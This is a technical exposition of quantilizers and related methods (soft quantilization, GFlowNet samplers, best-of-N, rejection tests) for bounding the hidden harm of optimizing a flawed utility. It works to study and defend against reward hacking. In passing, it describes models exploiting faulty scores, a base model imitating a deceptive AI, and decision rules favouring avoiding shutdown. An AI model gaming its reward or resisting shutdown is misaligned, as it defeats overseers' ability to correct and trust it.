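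Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces her abstract. Her example is a system tasked with winning money on the stock market. If its utility function doesn't account for market crashes, a maximizer has no reason to avoid causing one.

### The cost guarantee

Let b(x) be the probability of plan x under the base distribution, which is the trusted source, and let U(x) be the plan's utility. Choose a fraction q between 0 and 1. Sort the plans from highest utility to lowest, and keep plans from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. The quantilizer chooses each of these plans with probability

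$$Q(x)=\frac{b(x)}{q}$$

and never chooses any other. (Here q is a fraction, not the sampler's distribution q(x) from earlier sections.) If several plans tie at the cut-off, they can share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities, as in the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the plans that the base can produce.

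Now suppose that each plan has a hidden cost c(x), which the utility function omits and which is never negative. Since Q(x) is at most b(x)/q for every plan,

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\sum_x\frac{b(x)}{q}\,c(x)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_b[c]$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. This bound holds for any utility function, even a badly wrong one, and it doesn't require knowing which plans are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that one has to trust the base distribution as a whole but not each action in it.

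Suppose there are a million equally likely plans. Ten are catastrophic, but the utility function gives them the top score of 1 and gives all the others 0.5. A draw from the base distribution has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic. A maximizer always chooses a catastrophic plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from 10,000 plans, the ten catastrophic ones and 9,990 others, so its risk is 1 in 1,000. That is 100 times the base risk, the most the guarantee allows.

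Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other rule does better on these terms. The rule's expected cost must be at most 1/q times the base's for every possible cost function. For any plan x, one such function assigns a cost of 1 to x and 0 to every other plan, so the probability of x can be at most b(x)/q. Under these caps, expected utility is highest when the best plan gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what the quantilizer does.

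Choosing q requires an estimate of how costly the base is. If utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base and the hidden cost averages 0.005, a quantilizer's true value is at least 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q:

| q | Average utility | Hidden cost at most | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

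Someone who sees only the utility column would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* warns of this temptation, because performance appears to improve while the risk rises, and failure may then come suddenly.

The guarantee also depends on the hidden part being a cost. Carey allows it to be a benefit as well, and assumes only that its average under the base is at least −k. If the hidden benefit of a plan can be as large as c, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q. For example, nine-tenths of ordinary plans might have a hidden benefit of 1, while the tenth with the highest utility has a hidden harm of 9.05. The hidden part then averages only −0.005 under the base, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always causes the harm. If hidden benefits have no limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee, unless the hidden harm of any one plan is limited. In that case, Carey proves that imitation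 or maximization gives a better guarantee than quantilization.

### Replacing the cut-off with a weight

A sharp cut-off is only one way to favour good plans. We can instead multiply each plan's base probability by a weight w(U(x)) that rises with utility, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$Q(x)=\frac{b(x)\,w(U(x))}{\mathbb{E}_b[w]}\qquad\qquad \frac{Q(x)}{b(x)}\;\le\;A=\frac{\max w}{\mathbb{E}_b[w]}$$

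This is soft quantilization. The same proof gives the cost guarantee, with A in place of 1/q. The sharp cut-off is the case where w is 1 for the top fraction q and 0 for the rest, so the largest weight is 1, the average weight is q, and A = 1/q.

A common choice is w = exp(βU), where β is the reward exponent. In the million-plan example, it gives these risks:

| Rule | Probability of catastrophe | Multiple of the base risk |
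|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Weight exp(βU), β = 5 | 0.00012 | 12 |
| Weight exp(βU), β = 9.2 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Weight exp(βU), β = 20 | 0.18 | 18,000 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100,000 |

Between β = 5 and β = 20, the risk rises about 1,500-fold. The same β can also give very different values of A on different problems. If a tenth of the plans had a utility of 1, instead of ten in a million, A would be about 10 at β = 20. Without further information, we can only say that A is at most exp(β × (highest utility − average utility)), because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. A quantilizer's limit of 1/q, by contrast, holds for any base and any utility function. Anyone who uses an exponential weight should therefore report A as well as β.

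For a given A, the sharp cut-off gives the highest average utility. If utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and A is 10, a quantilizer averages 0.95 and an exponential weight averages 0.90. But the exponential weight reaches a given average utility with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that exponential weighting is the solution to the standard problem of fine-tuning a language model on human feedback, which trades reward against KL divergence from the original model.

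A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare disasters than a limit on A. The exponential weight in the last example has a KL divergence of 1.3 from its base. Another distribution with the same divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 12%. With A = 10, that probability could rise to at most one in 100,000.

### The reward that makes a quantilizer

A discussion in a newsletter from Forethought calls it an open problem how one would actually train a quantilizer. GFlowNets suggest an answer, since we can write the quantilizer's target as a reward:

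$$R(x)=b(x)\,w(U(x))$$

A sampler that draws plans in proportion to this reward is exactly the soft quantilizer above. The base probabilities add to one, so the partition function Z is the average weight under the base. A is the largest weight divided by Z. In the example with β = 5, Z is 12.2 and the largest weight is 148, which gives A = 12.2. The guarantee applies to the trained network only to the extent that it matches this target.

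The balance losses can't handle a weight of exactly zero, but a small floor avoids the problem. If w is 1 for the top 1% and 0.001 for everything else, A is 91 instead of 100, and about 9% of the draws come from below the cut-off.

Most of the samplers in earlier sections leave out the factor b(x) and draw objects in proportion to a reward that measures only quality. They can be described as soft quantilizers whose base is the uniform distribution over all objects, which nobody has judged safe. Suppose the million plans above are the ones that careful people might choose, and the network can also build 99 million others that no careful person would consider. If 1% of those others are disastrous, about 1% of uniform draws end in disaster, which is 1,000 times the rate for the trusted base. Multiplying that risk by 100 gives a limit of 99%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

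The uniform distribution also depends on how plans are written down. If the description records the order of two unrelated errands, one plan becomes two and gets twice the probability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* includes quantilization over a uniform base distribution among its "retargetable" decision rules. For most utility functions, such rules tend to choose from the larger set of options, which can favour actions that keep many options open, such as avoiding shutdown.

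A uniform base can be reasonable if there is an argument for it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that observes incorrect rewards in a few corrupt states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If 100 states are truly good and five corrupt ones only look good, it ends up in a corrupt state 5 times out of 105. A maximizer would go to a corrupt state whenever one had the highest observed reward. The random choice relies on the assumption that corrupt states are few compared with good ones.

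For plans with several steps, it also matters whether the weight applies to the whole plan or to each step. If an agent makes ten decisions and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1, some sequences of decisions can become 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as under the base, and a harm that depends on the whole sequence could become more likely by the same factor. Quantilizing complete plans with q = 0.1 limits this factor to 10. To sample complete plans this way one step at a time, the agent needs to know the total weighted probability of the plans that continue from each possible step, which the learned flows of a GFlowNet estimate.

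### A language model as the base distribution

To calculate the reward, we need the base probability of any plan. A language model can supply this but a collection of good plans can't, because a language model gives each text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, fine-tune language models with GFlowNet losses to sample from distributions proportional to b(x)w(x). In one of these, b(x) is the model's own probability for a text and w(x) is a score for how well the text meets a constraint.

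Their main application is to reasoning. Given a question and its answer, they train the model to sample chains of reasoning with the reward

$$R(\text{chain})=p(\text{chain}\mid\text{question})\times p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, chain})$$

The base is the original model's distribution over chains of reasoning, and each chain's weight is the probability that it leads to the right answer. The weight is at most 1, and its average under the base is the original model's overall probability of reaching the answer. If that probability is one in ten, no chain becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base.

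The network being trained starts as a copy of the original model, so A is initially 1. Training trajectories come from the current model, a version of it at a different temperature, and a replay buffer. The loss is a form of subtrajectory balance for texts that can stop at any token.

One test had the model sum and subtract integers with a calculator that handles only two numbers at a time. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with answers. Training used problems with three or four numbers:

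| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The PPO result is an example of the failure that quantilizers are meant to prevent. The PPO-trained model's outputs had high rewards but didn't even use the calculator correctly, because the original model, which supplied the reward, couldn't distinguish good reasoning from bad. The sampler avoided this failure, but its accuracy doesn't show how large its density ratios were.

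A simpler experiment shows that starting from a trusted model doesn't make that model the base distribution. Hu and colleagues asked a language model for random integers from 0 to 100. The original model strongly favored some numbers, and PPO with an equal reward for every valid number left this bias in place. GFlowNet training with a uniform target removed it almost completely, as intended, reducing the KL divergence from 3.37 to 0.0001. In a planner, the same procedure would erase the tendencies that made the original model trustworthy, unless the reward included b(x).

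A fine-tuned model also inherits the base model's faults. Hu, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge but not the knowledge itself, so false beliefs and poor calibration remain.

### Drawing many plans and filtering them

We can also build a quantilizer without training anything. The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N plans from the base and takes the one with the highest utility. A plan can win only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability, so A is at most N. In the million-plan example, the best of 100 draws is catastrophic 0.1% of the time, the same rate as the quantilizer with q = 0.01.

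Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive quantilizers in another way. They look for the policy with the highest score, minus a penalty for density ratios above a limit M, and prove that this policy samples from the top 1/M of the reference model's outputs. To approximate it, they draw N outputs and pick one at random from the best N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, they pick one of the best ten.

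Unlike with best-of-N, extra draws don't increase the optimization pressure. Let ε be the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that the learned score ranks wrongly. In Sriraman and Block's bounds, the loss from exploiting those errors grows with N × ε for best-of-N but with M × ε for their method, so raising N alone doesn't loosen the bound.

They also claim that their procedure is within a total variation distance of 1/N of the exact quantilizer, but this can't be right in general. With N = M = 100, all 100 draws miss the top 1% about 37% of the time, so the distance is at least 0.37. With N = 1,000 and M still 100, the chosen output is outside the top 1% about 12% of the time. These misses reduce utility but don't break the cost guarantee, because no output becomes more than M times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

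Their theory measures success by win rate, or how often an output beats an ordinary one, so a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 outputs lowers it by at most 0.001. Taylor's guarantee is therefore the relevant one when a single bad plan could do great harm.

Filtering also gives an exact soft quantilizer. We draw a plan from the base, accept it with probability w(U(x))/max w, and try again if we reject it. The average acceptance probability is 1/A, so accepting one plan takes A draws on average. A also measures how much the risk can grow.

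### When training pays for itself

A trained sampler produces each plan in one attempt, and *Proof Flow* (2024), which applies GFlowNet fine-tuning to formal proofs, makes the usual argument that later uses share the cost of training. For a rough comparison, suppose that training takes a million trajectories and that each uses as much computation as three plain draws from the base:

| Weight in the million-plan example | Draws per plan when filtering | Plans needed before training is cheaper |
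|---|---|---|
| exp(βU), β = 5 | 12 | about 270,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | about 30,000 |
| exp(βU), β = 20 | 18,000 | about 170 |

Training a sampler therefore becomes worthwhile soonest when A is large, which is where the guarantee is weakest. With A around 10 or 100, filtering is practical for most decisions and limits the density ratio by construction, so a sampler trained for one narrow task would rarely be worth it. Training makes more sense if a single network handles many tasks, if a user can't wait for 100 draws, or if evaluating the utility takes a lot of time or compute. Filtering has to evaluate every draw each time, whereas a trained sampler needs no evaluations after training.

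Sriraman and Block prove that methods that can only draw and score samples sometimes need about M draws to get close to the best policy with a density ratio of M. A trained network can avoid this because it has learned where the high-scoring plans are, but relying on what it has learned can also cause errors that filtering can't.

A comment on the post discussed below suggests a middle course of filtering plans once and training a student model on those that pass. This avoids balance losses but needs enough passing plans for the student to learn from.

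### Is a limited optimizer useful enough?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that quantilizing adds little to a good generative model. Selecting the best of 1/q samples gives only log₂(1/q) bits of benefit. The best of 100 draws gives 6.6 bits, and each further bit doubles both the computation and the limit on risk. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that bigger models would probably be a better use of the computation.

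Whether 6.6 bits are enough depends on how rare good plans are. If the base would solve a problem once in 100 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can solve it nearly every time. With a base risk of one in 100,000, its risk of catastrophe is then at most 0.1%. If the base would succeed only once in a million attempts, q has to be about one in a million, and the guarantee is uninformative unless the base risk is far below that. The post gives quantum chemistry that a typical good person could not do as an example of a problem out of reach.

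The post also points out that a base model trained on human text can imitate many kinds of author. Selecting increasingly unlikely outputs raises the chance that the model is imitating one who is very capable but not well-meaning, such as a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. The 1/q limit covers this case only if the base risk already counts such authors, and a rare imitation would be hard to find in ordinary samples.

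One reply said that the post makes the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that optimize without a trusted base, in cases where light filtering is enough. The same commenter thought that an unsafe base distribution was the bigger danger. Another comment said that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper bound, but the proof shows that a finite average cost under the base is enough. That average is hard to estimate if most of it comes from disasters too rare to have appeared yet, so the author's scepticism about finding useful bounds is still reasonable.

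Google DeepMind made a similar judgement about usefulness in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It expects that limiting optimization would significantly reduce performance, because the limit restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the objective is sound, and it doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify the loss. The objection is strongest for open-ended agents that compete with maximizers on hard tasks. It is weaker where mild optimization achieves most of the possible gain. In the earlier example, q = 0.1 raises average utility from 0.5 to 0.95, and a maximizer could add only 0.05 more.

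Carey's experiments gave mixed results. He used three video games, giving the agents a misleading proxy reward in two and penalizing a trick that the game score doesn't discourage in the third. His quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations. In all three games, they beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true reward, because those agents exploited the proxy. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of these was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Small datasets may explain part of this. There were 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper but only 380 for pinball, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had about four pinball games to imitate.

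A more recent test used models that control robots from images and instructions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) draws 75 candidate actions and picks among them with probabilities that depend on a verifier's scores. The original policy completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection (β = 0.5) lost most of the gain, and very sharp selection favored actions the verifier had overrated. No value of β was best on both safety and task completion for every type of scoring error, so the study calls soft selection a modest mitigation.

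These results fit the argument in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward. If the scores are wrong for ordinary plans, a quantilizer will choose poor plans, although it still limits how bad they can be relative to the base distribution.

*Embedded Agency* raises the separate problem that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one. When it modifies itself or builds another system, nothing in its utility function favours a successor that also quantilizes. "Write a program that maximizes U" might even score in the top 1% of plans. The cost guarantee still applies, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most 100 times as often as the base would. This limit protects people only if the base almost never produces such plans, and a base that learned from programmers who build optimizers may produce them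 fairly often.

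## How could hidden optimization pressure return, and can it be bounded?

The cost guarantee in the previous section limits the density ratio, which is the sampler's probability of a plan divided by the plan's base probability. The declared limit, A, comes from the target distribution. But a trained network only approximates its target, and people often select among its outputs afterward, so the actual ratio can exceed A. Hidden optimization pressure is any favouring of high-scoring plans beyond what the declared target, q or β implies.

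We can measure optimization pressure with the earlier example, in which ten of a million equally likely plans are catastrophic but have the top score. With the weight exp(βU) and β = 5, an exact sampler draws a catastrophic plan with probability 0.00012, about 12 times the base rate.

### Flat samplers and raised exponents

Trained GFlowNets usually optimize less strongly than intended. Shen and colleagues found that they tend to draw low-reward objects too often, which fits the earlier slope of 0.58 between log-probability and log-reward. With that slope, a sampler trained at β = 5 in our example would behave as if β were 2.9, and the risk would fall to about 0.00004.

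But some low-reward plans are dangerous. A soft quantilizer's reward is b(x)w(U(x)), so a plan can have a low reward just because careful people almost never choose it. In the earlier example, no careful person would consider 99 million of the plans, and 1% of those are disastrous. If a sampler draws from this group 1% of the time, that error alone causes a disaster about once in 10,000 draws, which nearly doubles the total risk.

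Users often respond to a flat sampler by raising the exponent β. Shen and colleagues say that exponents between 3 and 10 are common because they help training find high-reward objects. Someone who wants a flat sampler to behave as if β were 5 might set β to 8.6. If a later training run fits its target better, the same setting gives a density ratio of about 74 instead of 12. The sampler has improved by every accuracy measure, but its risk of catastrophe is six times what the user intended.

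The exponent should also apply only to the weight w, because raising the whole reward to a power would change the base distribution into one that nobody has judged safe.

### Replay and the modes found first

Shen and colleagues use prioritized replay to correct samplers whose distributions are too flat. In each training round, they draw a fixed share of the replayed objects from the highest-scoring ones seen so far and the rest from the others. Yu and colleagues' local search for reasoning plans similarly adds variations on the best plan in each batch. When training uses a balance loss, neither method changes the zero-loss solution, but both affect which errors remain when training stops.

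These errors can be dangerous because they can make some plans too likely. The loss can look converged while the sampler misses whole regions, as Younis and colleagues also warn. If the sampler never leaves a region that holds a fraction f of the total reward, every plan there becomes 1/f times as likely as it should be.

Suppose training in our example finds the ten catastrophic plans early, because they score highest, along with 9,990 others. If the sampler fits these 10,000 plans perfectly and never draws any others, 1.2% of its draws are catastrophic, about 100 times the target's rate, even though the loss on its own trajectories is zero.

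In the earlier experiments, samplers often concentrated on the first modes they found. Those experiments didn't compare the samples with a trusted base, so we don't know how large this effect would be for plans. The clearest overshoot in them came from the forward-looking loss without its constraint on finished objects, not from replay.

### Scores that are wrong where data are thin

A learned utility function is least reliable for plans unlike those in its training data, and a trusted base rarely produces such plans. The cost guarantee holds for any utility function, but the value of A depends on the largest weight. At β = 5, overrating a plan's utility by 1 multiplies its weight by about 148, and overrating it by 2 does so by about 22,000. An estimate of A from the plans seen so far will miss such errors, while a sampler trained to seek high rewards may find them.

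We can prevent this by capping w in advance. A is then at most the cap divided by the average weight under the base, however much the utility function overrates a plan.

### Picking the best of several plans

Many of the earlier studies draw 20, 40 or even 1,000 objects and keep the best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives the exact effect of this selection on the distribution. Let u be an output's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the base has a uniformly distributed rank, whereas the winner of n draws has the density

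$$p_n(u)=n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

Keeping the highest-scoring of n draws makes the top-scoring outputs almost n times as likely. If the draws come from a trained sampler, this factor multiplies the density ratio that the sampler already has. If a user draws 16 plans from the exact sampler at β = 5 and keeps the one with the highest score, the risk of catastrophe rises from 0.00012 to 0.0019, the same as for one draw at β = 10.5.

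*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also proves that, under certain conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or has a single turning point. For example, suppose that a plan's true value equals its rank u, except that the score overrates the top 1% of plans, whose true value is −5:

| Number of draws | Average rank of the winner | Chance that the winner is an overrated plan | Average true value |
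|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 26% | −0.59 |

The density ratio is at most n in every row. This limits how much harm selection can add, but doesn't ensure that selection helps.

The study's remedy is softer selection, which picks among the n draws with probabilities that rise with the score. In one experiment, the proxy score and the true reward disagreed only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses, yet well-chosen soft selection still gave about 10% more true reward than taking the best of about 50 draws. But finding the right softness requires true scores for a sample of outputs, and a sample of ordinary size is unlikely to contain a rare disastrous one.

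Another proposal in the study is to draw a random number of outputs, one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ, and keep the best. The density ratio to the base then peaks at μ + 1, the average number of draws, for the top-ranked outputs. When score ranks are uniform, the result is within a KL divergence of 0.007 of an exponential weighting of the ranks with the same average. The method is therefore a simple way to approximate a soft quantilizer by sampling directly from the base.

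Khattar and colleagues, who ran the robot experiments described in the previous section, also measured how selection exploits errors in the scores. A policy proposes N short action sequences, and a verifier simulates each one and chooses the best. The researchers added errors to the verifier's simulation, then counted the decisions in which it predicted no safety violation but the chosen action caused one:

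| Error in the verifier | N = 5 | N = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in predicted object positions | 95 | 161 |
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 17 | 50 |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 16 | 42 |

Discarding every action the verifier predicts to be unsafe can't prevent these violations, because the verifier predicted that the violating actions were safe. The counts rose by factors of 1.7 to 2.9 while N rose fifteenfold, so the growth was far below the worst case.

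Selection still helped on average. Over all 60 test cases, the robot safely completed 47.0% of episodes at N = 75, up from 43.8% without selection and compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. But selection did harm on some tasks. In one group involving simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as N increased from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose these tasks because they show the effect strongly, so the results don't indicate how often it happens.

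Repeatedly changing a good plan to find a better one is riskier than best-of-n. Each change can lead further from anything the base would produce, so the number of plans examined doesn't limit the density ratio.

### Small changes at every step

In the robot experiments, the verifier chose again every five control steps, up to 40 times in an episode. The limits on these choices multiply, as they did for the ten separately quantilized decisions in the previous section. If each step can become up to r times as likely as under the base, a plan with T steps can become up to r<sup>T</sup> times as likely. At N = 75, the limit on the density ratio of the whole sequence of choices is therefore 75<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>75</sup>, which is too large to give any protection.

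Even a small r allows a large ratio in long plans. With r = 1.1, the limit is 6.7 after 20 steps and about 14,000 after 100. To keep the ratio below 12 over 100 steps, r can be at most 1.025.

A common example is sampling a language model at a lower temperature, which raises each token's probability to a power and then normalizes. At a temperature of 0.6, if a token has a probability of 90% and only one alternative, its probability rises to 97.5%. A text that takes the likelier token at 100 such points becomes about 3,000 times as likely. A user who carefully trains a sampler and then lowers the temperature is no longer sampling from the declared target.

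### Search inside the network

The network itself might also search. To choose a step correctly, a GFlowNet must estimate the total reward of all the objects it could reach afterward, and one way to do that is to work through possible continuations internally. This is harmless as long as the estimates are correct, but the network might learn to look for the best continuation instead of adding up the rewards of all of them.

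Suppose one step leads to a single plan with a reward of 10, and another leads to 90 plans with a reward of 1 each. The correct flows are 10 and 90, so an exact sampler takes the first step 10% of the time. A network that weighted each step by only the reward of its best plan would take the first step 91% of the time.

The GFlowNet experiments in earlier sections measured only the samplers' outputs, so they provide no direct evidence for or against internal search in the networks. If internal search did cause errors of this kind, the sampler would give the best plans too high a probability. A check on its output probabilities could therefore catch the problem even if no one knew the cause.

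### Why a small average error is not enough

In our example, the target's risk of catastrophe is 0.00012. A sampler at a total variation distance of 0.01 from the target can have a risk of 0.0101, about 84 times as high, and its reverse KL divergence from the target may be only 0.035. Catastrophic plans are then about 1,000 times as likely under the sampler as under the base, compared with 12 times as likely under the target.

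Ruling this out would require a very small training loss. For the error to add at most 0.0001 to the risk, the total variation distance must be at most 0.0001. Under the bound of Hu and colleagues from an earlier section, the average loss would then have to be below 0.00000002, even with a coverage ratio of 1. This corresponds to a typical mismatch of 0.02% between the forward and backward flows of a trajectory.

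A limit on the error for each plan would be much more useful. If no plan were more than 1% likelier than under the target, the risk couldn't rise by more than 1% of its value. Lei and colleagues' bound is a limit of this kind, but it assumes a small loss on every possible trajectory, which nobody can check in a large space.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fine-tunes a language model on a learned score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The penalty also controls an average quantity. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study whether it protects against errors in the score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

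They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The answer depends on how often X is extremely large. X has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score has a heavy tail under the original model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Their proof raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. This raises the average score by at least about c, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/Pr(X > t)), where X is the score under the original model. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t grows.

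For a worked example, let the error be at least 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x<sup>3</sup>, and let c be 10:

| Threshold t | Probability above t, original model | Probability above t, new policy | Density ratio | KL divergence | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 | about 15 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 10 million | 0.15 | about 15 |
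| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>−18</sup> | 0.001% | 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.0003 | about 15 |

The KL divergence falls towards zero while the density ratio grows without limit. In all three rows, the higher score comes entirely from the error, so the true value needn't improve.

A limit on the density ratio prevents this. With a limit of 10, a policy's average error can't exceed 3.2, compared with 1.5 under the original model. A policy reaches that maximum by drawing only from the tenth of outputs with the largest errors.

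In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues study a model that samples normally but keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer with a sharp cut-off does. They assume that X has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, is independent of V, and has a much heavier tail than V. As the threshold rises, the average true value then returns to that of the original model, because extreme scores come from extreme errors. A very selective quantilizer would therefore have a higher limit on its hidden cost but no gain in value.

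If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V is light-tailed with no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. But Kwa and colleagues warn that independence seems to fail in practice, and they show that light tails aren't enough without it. In their example, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score has large random errors only for outputs whose true value is between −1 and 1. Every extremely high score then belongs to a mediocre output, so strong selection for high scores brings the average true value back to zero.

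They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. For the larger model, 30,000 sequences of random tokens gave an ambiguous result. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest gains. A policy that produced the best sequence from this search 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. These results are fairly good evidence that the models weren't vulnerable to the low-KL failure. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

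Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure, which is a reason to cap w in a soft quantilizer. If utility is unbounded and heavy-tailed, the average of exp(βU) under the base can be infinite, and then the target distribution doesn't exist. A cap has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. In their example of a stock-trading agent, clipping the reward removes any incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

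### A rejection test

If the base probability b(x) of every plan is computable, we can limit the density ratio after training, whatever errors the sampler has. The following version of the test, for samplers that can build a plan in many orders, is derived here. Draw a trajectory τ that ends in plan x, and accept the plan with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{b(x)\,w(U(x))\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}{M\,P_F(\tau)}\right)$$

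where M is a positive constant that the user chooses. If the test rejects the plan, draw again. The fraction is the trajectory weight from earlier sections divided by M, so the test rejects plans that the sampler draws too often compared with its target.

1. The probability of drawing τ and accepting it is P<sub>F</sub>(τ) times the acceptance probability. This is at most b(x)w(U(x))P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x)/M.
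2. Add this up over all the trajectories that end in x. The backward probabilities sum to one, so the total is at most b(x)w(U(x))/M.
3. Let ρ be the acceptance rate, the share of all draws that pass. Dividing by ρ gives the probability Q(x) that the final choice is x:

$$Q(x)\;\le\;\frac{b(x)\,w(U(x))}{M\rho}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[c]\;\le\;\frac{\max w}{M\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_b[c]$$

for any hidden cost c that is never negative. The derivation assumes nothing about how well the network was trained. Replay, missed modes and internal search can change P<sub>F</sub>, but the test uses the actual value of P<sub>F</sub> for each draw.

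We can apply the test to the sampler with a total variation distance of 0.01 and a 1% risk of catastrophe. Suppose each plan has one trajectory. The average weight under the base is 12.2 and the largest weight is 148:

| M | Acceptance rate | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 0.0101 |
| 0.1 × average weight | 99.1% | 0.00123 |
| 0.5 × average weight | 99.0% | 0.000246 |
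| Average weight | 99.0% | 0.000123 |
| 10 × average weight | 10% | 0.000122 |

Setting M to the average weight under the base gives nearly the full protection while rejecting very few draws. The acceptance rate then equals one minus the total variation distance between the sampler's trajectories and the target's. With this test, a small average error guarantees that no plan is more than about 1% likelier to be drawn than under the target, even though that error gave little protection by itself. We can estimate the average weight by drawing plans from the base and averaging their weights. If the estimate is wrong, the bound still holds, but either it is looser or the test rejects more draws.

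The guarantee also needs an estimate of the acceptance rate ρ, which is easy to get because most draws are accepted. If 9,900 of 10,000 draws pass, we can be 95% confident that ρ is at least 0.988, and using this lower limit changes the bound by less than 0.2%. Estimating the risk of catastrophe directly to similar precision would take billions of draws.

We no longer need to know ρ if the system responds to a rejection by taking one plan from the base instead of drawing again. The density ratio is then at most (max w)/M + (1 − ρ), which is never more than (max w)/M + 1. In the example, this limits the probability of catastrophe to at most 0.000132 for any sampler, even an untrained one. A poor sampler only makes the system draw from the base more often.

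This test also improves the case for training a sampler. In the earlier comparison, filtering plans from the base at β = 5 took about 12 draws per accepted plan. An accurate sampler followed by the test takes about one draw and one utility evaluation per accepted plan, with nearly the same limit on the density ratio.

### Earlier forms of the test

The core of the method already appears in *Quantum Inspired Training for Boltzmann Machines* (2015), which uses rejection sampling with a constant that is too small for some configurations, always accepts those configurations, and bounds the resulting error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same kind of approximate rejection sampling to analyse best-of-n for language models. It credits the first analysis to Block and Polyanskiy in 2023, and measures how much of the target distribution is cut off by capping the weights.

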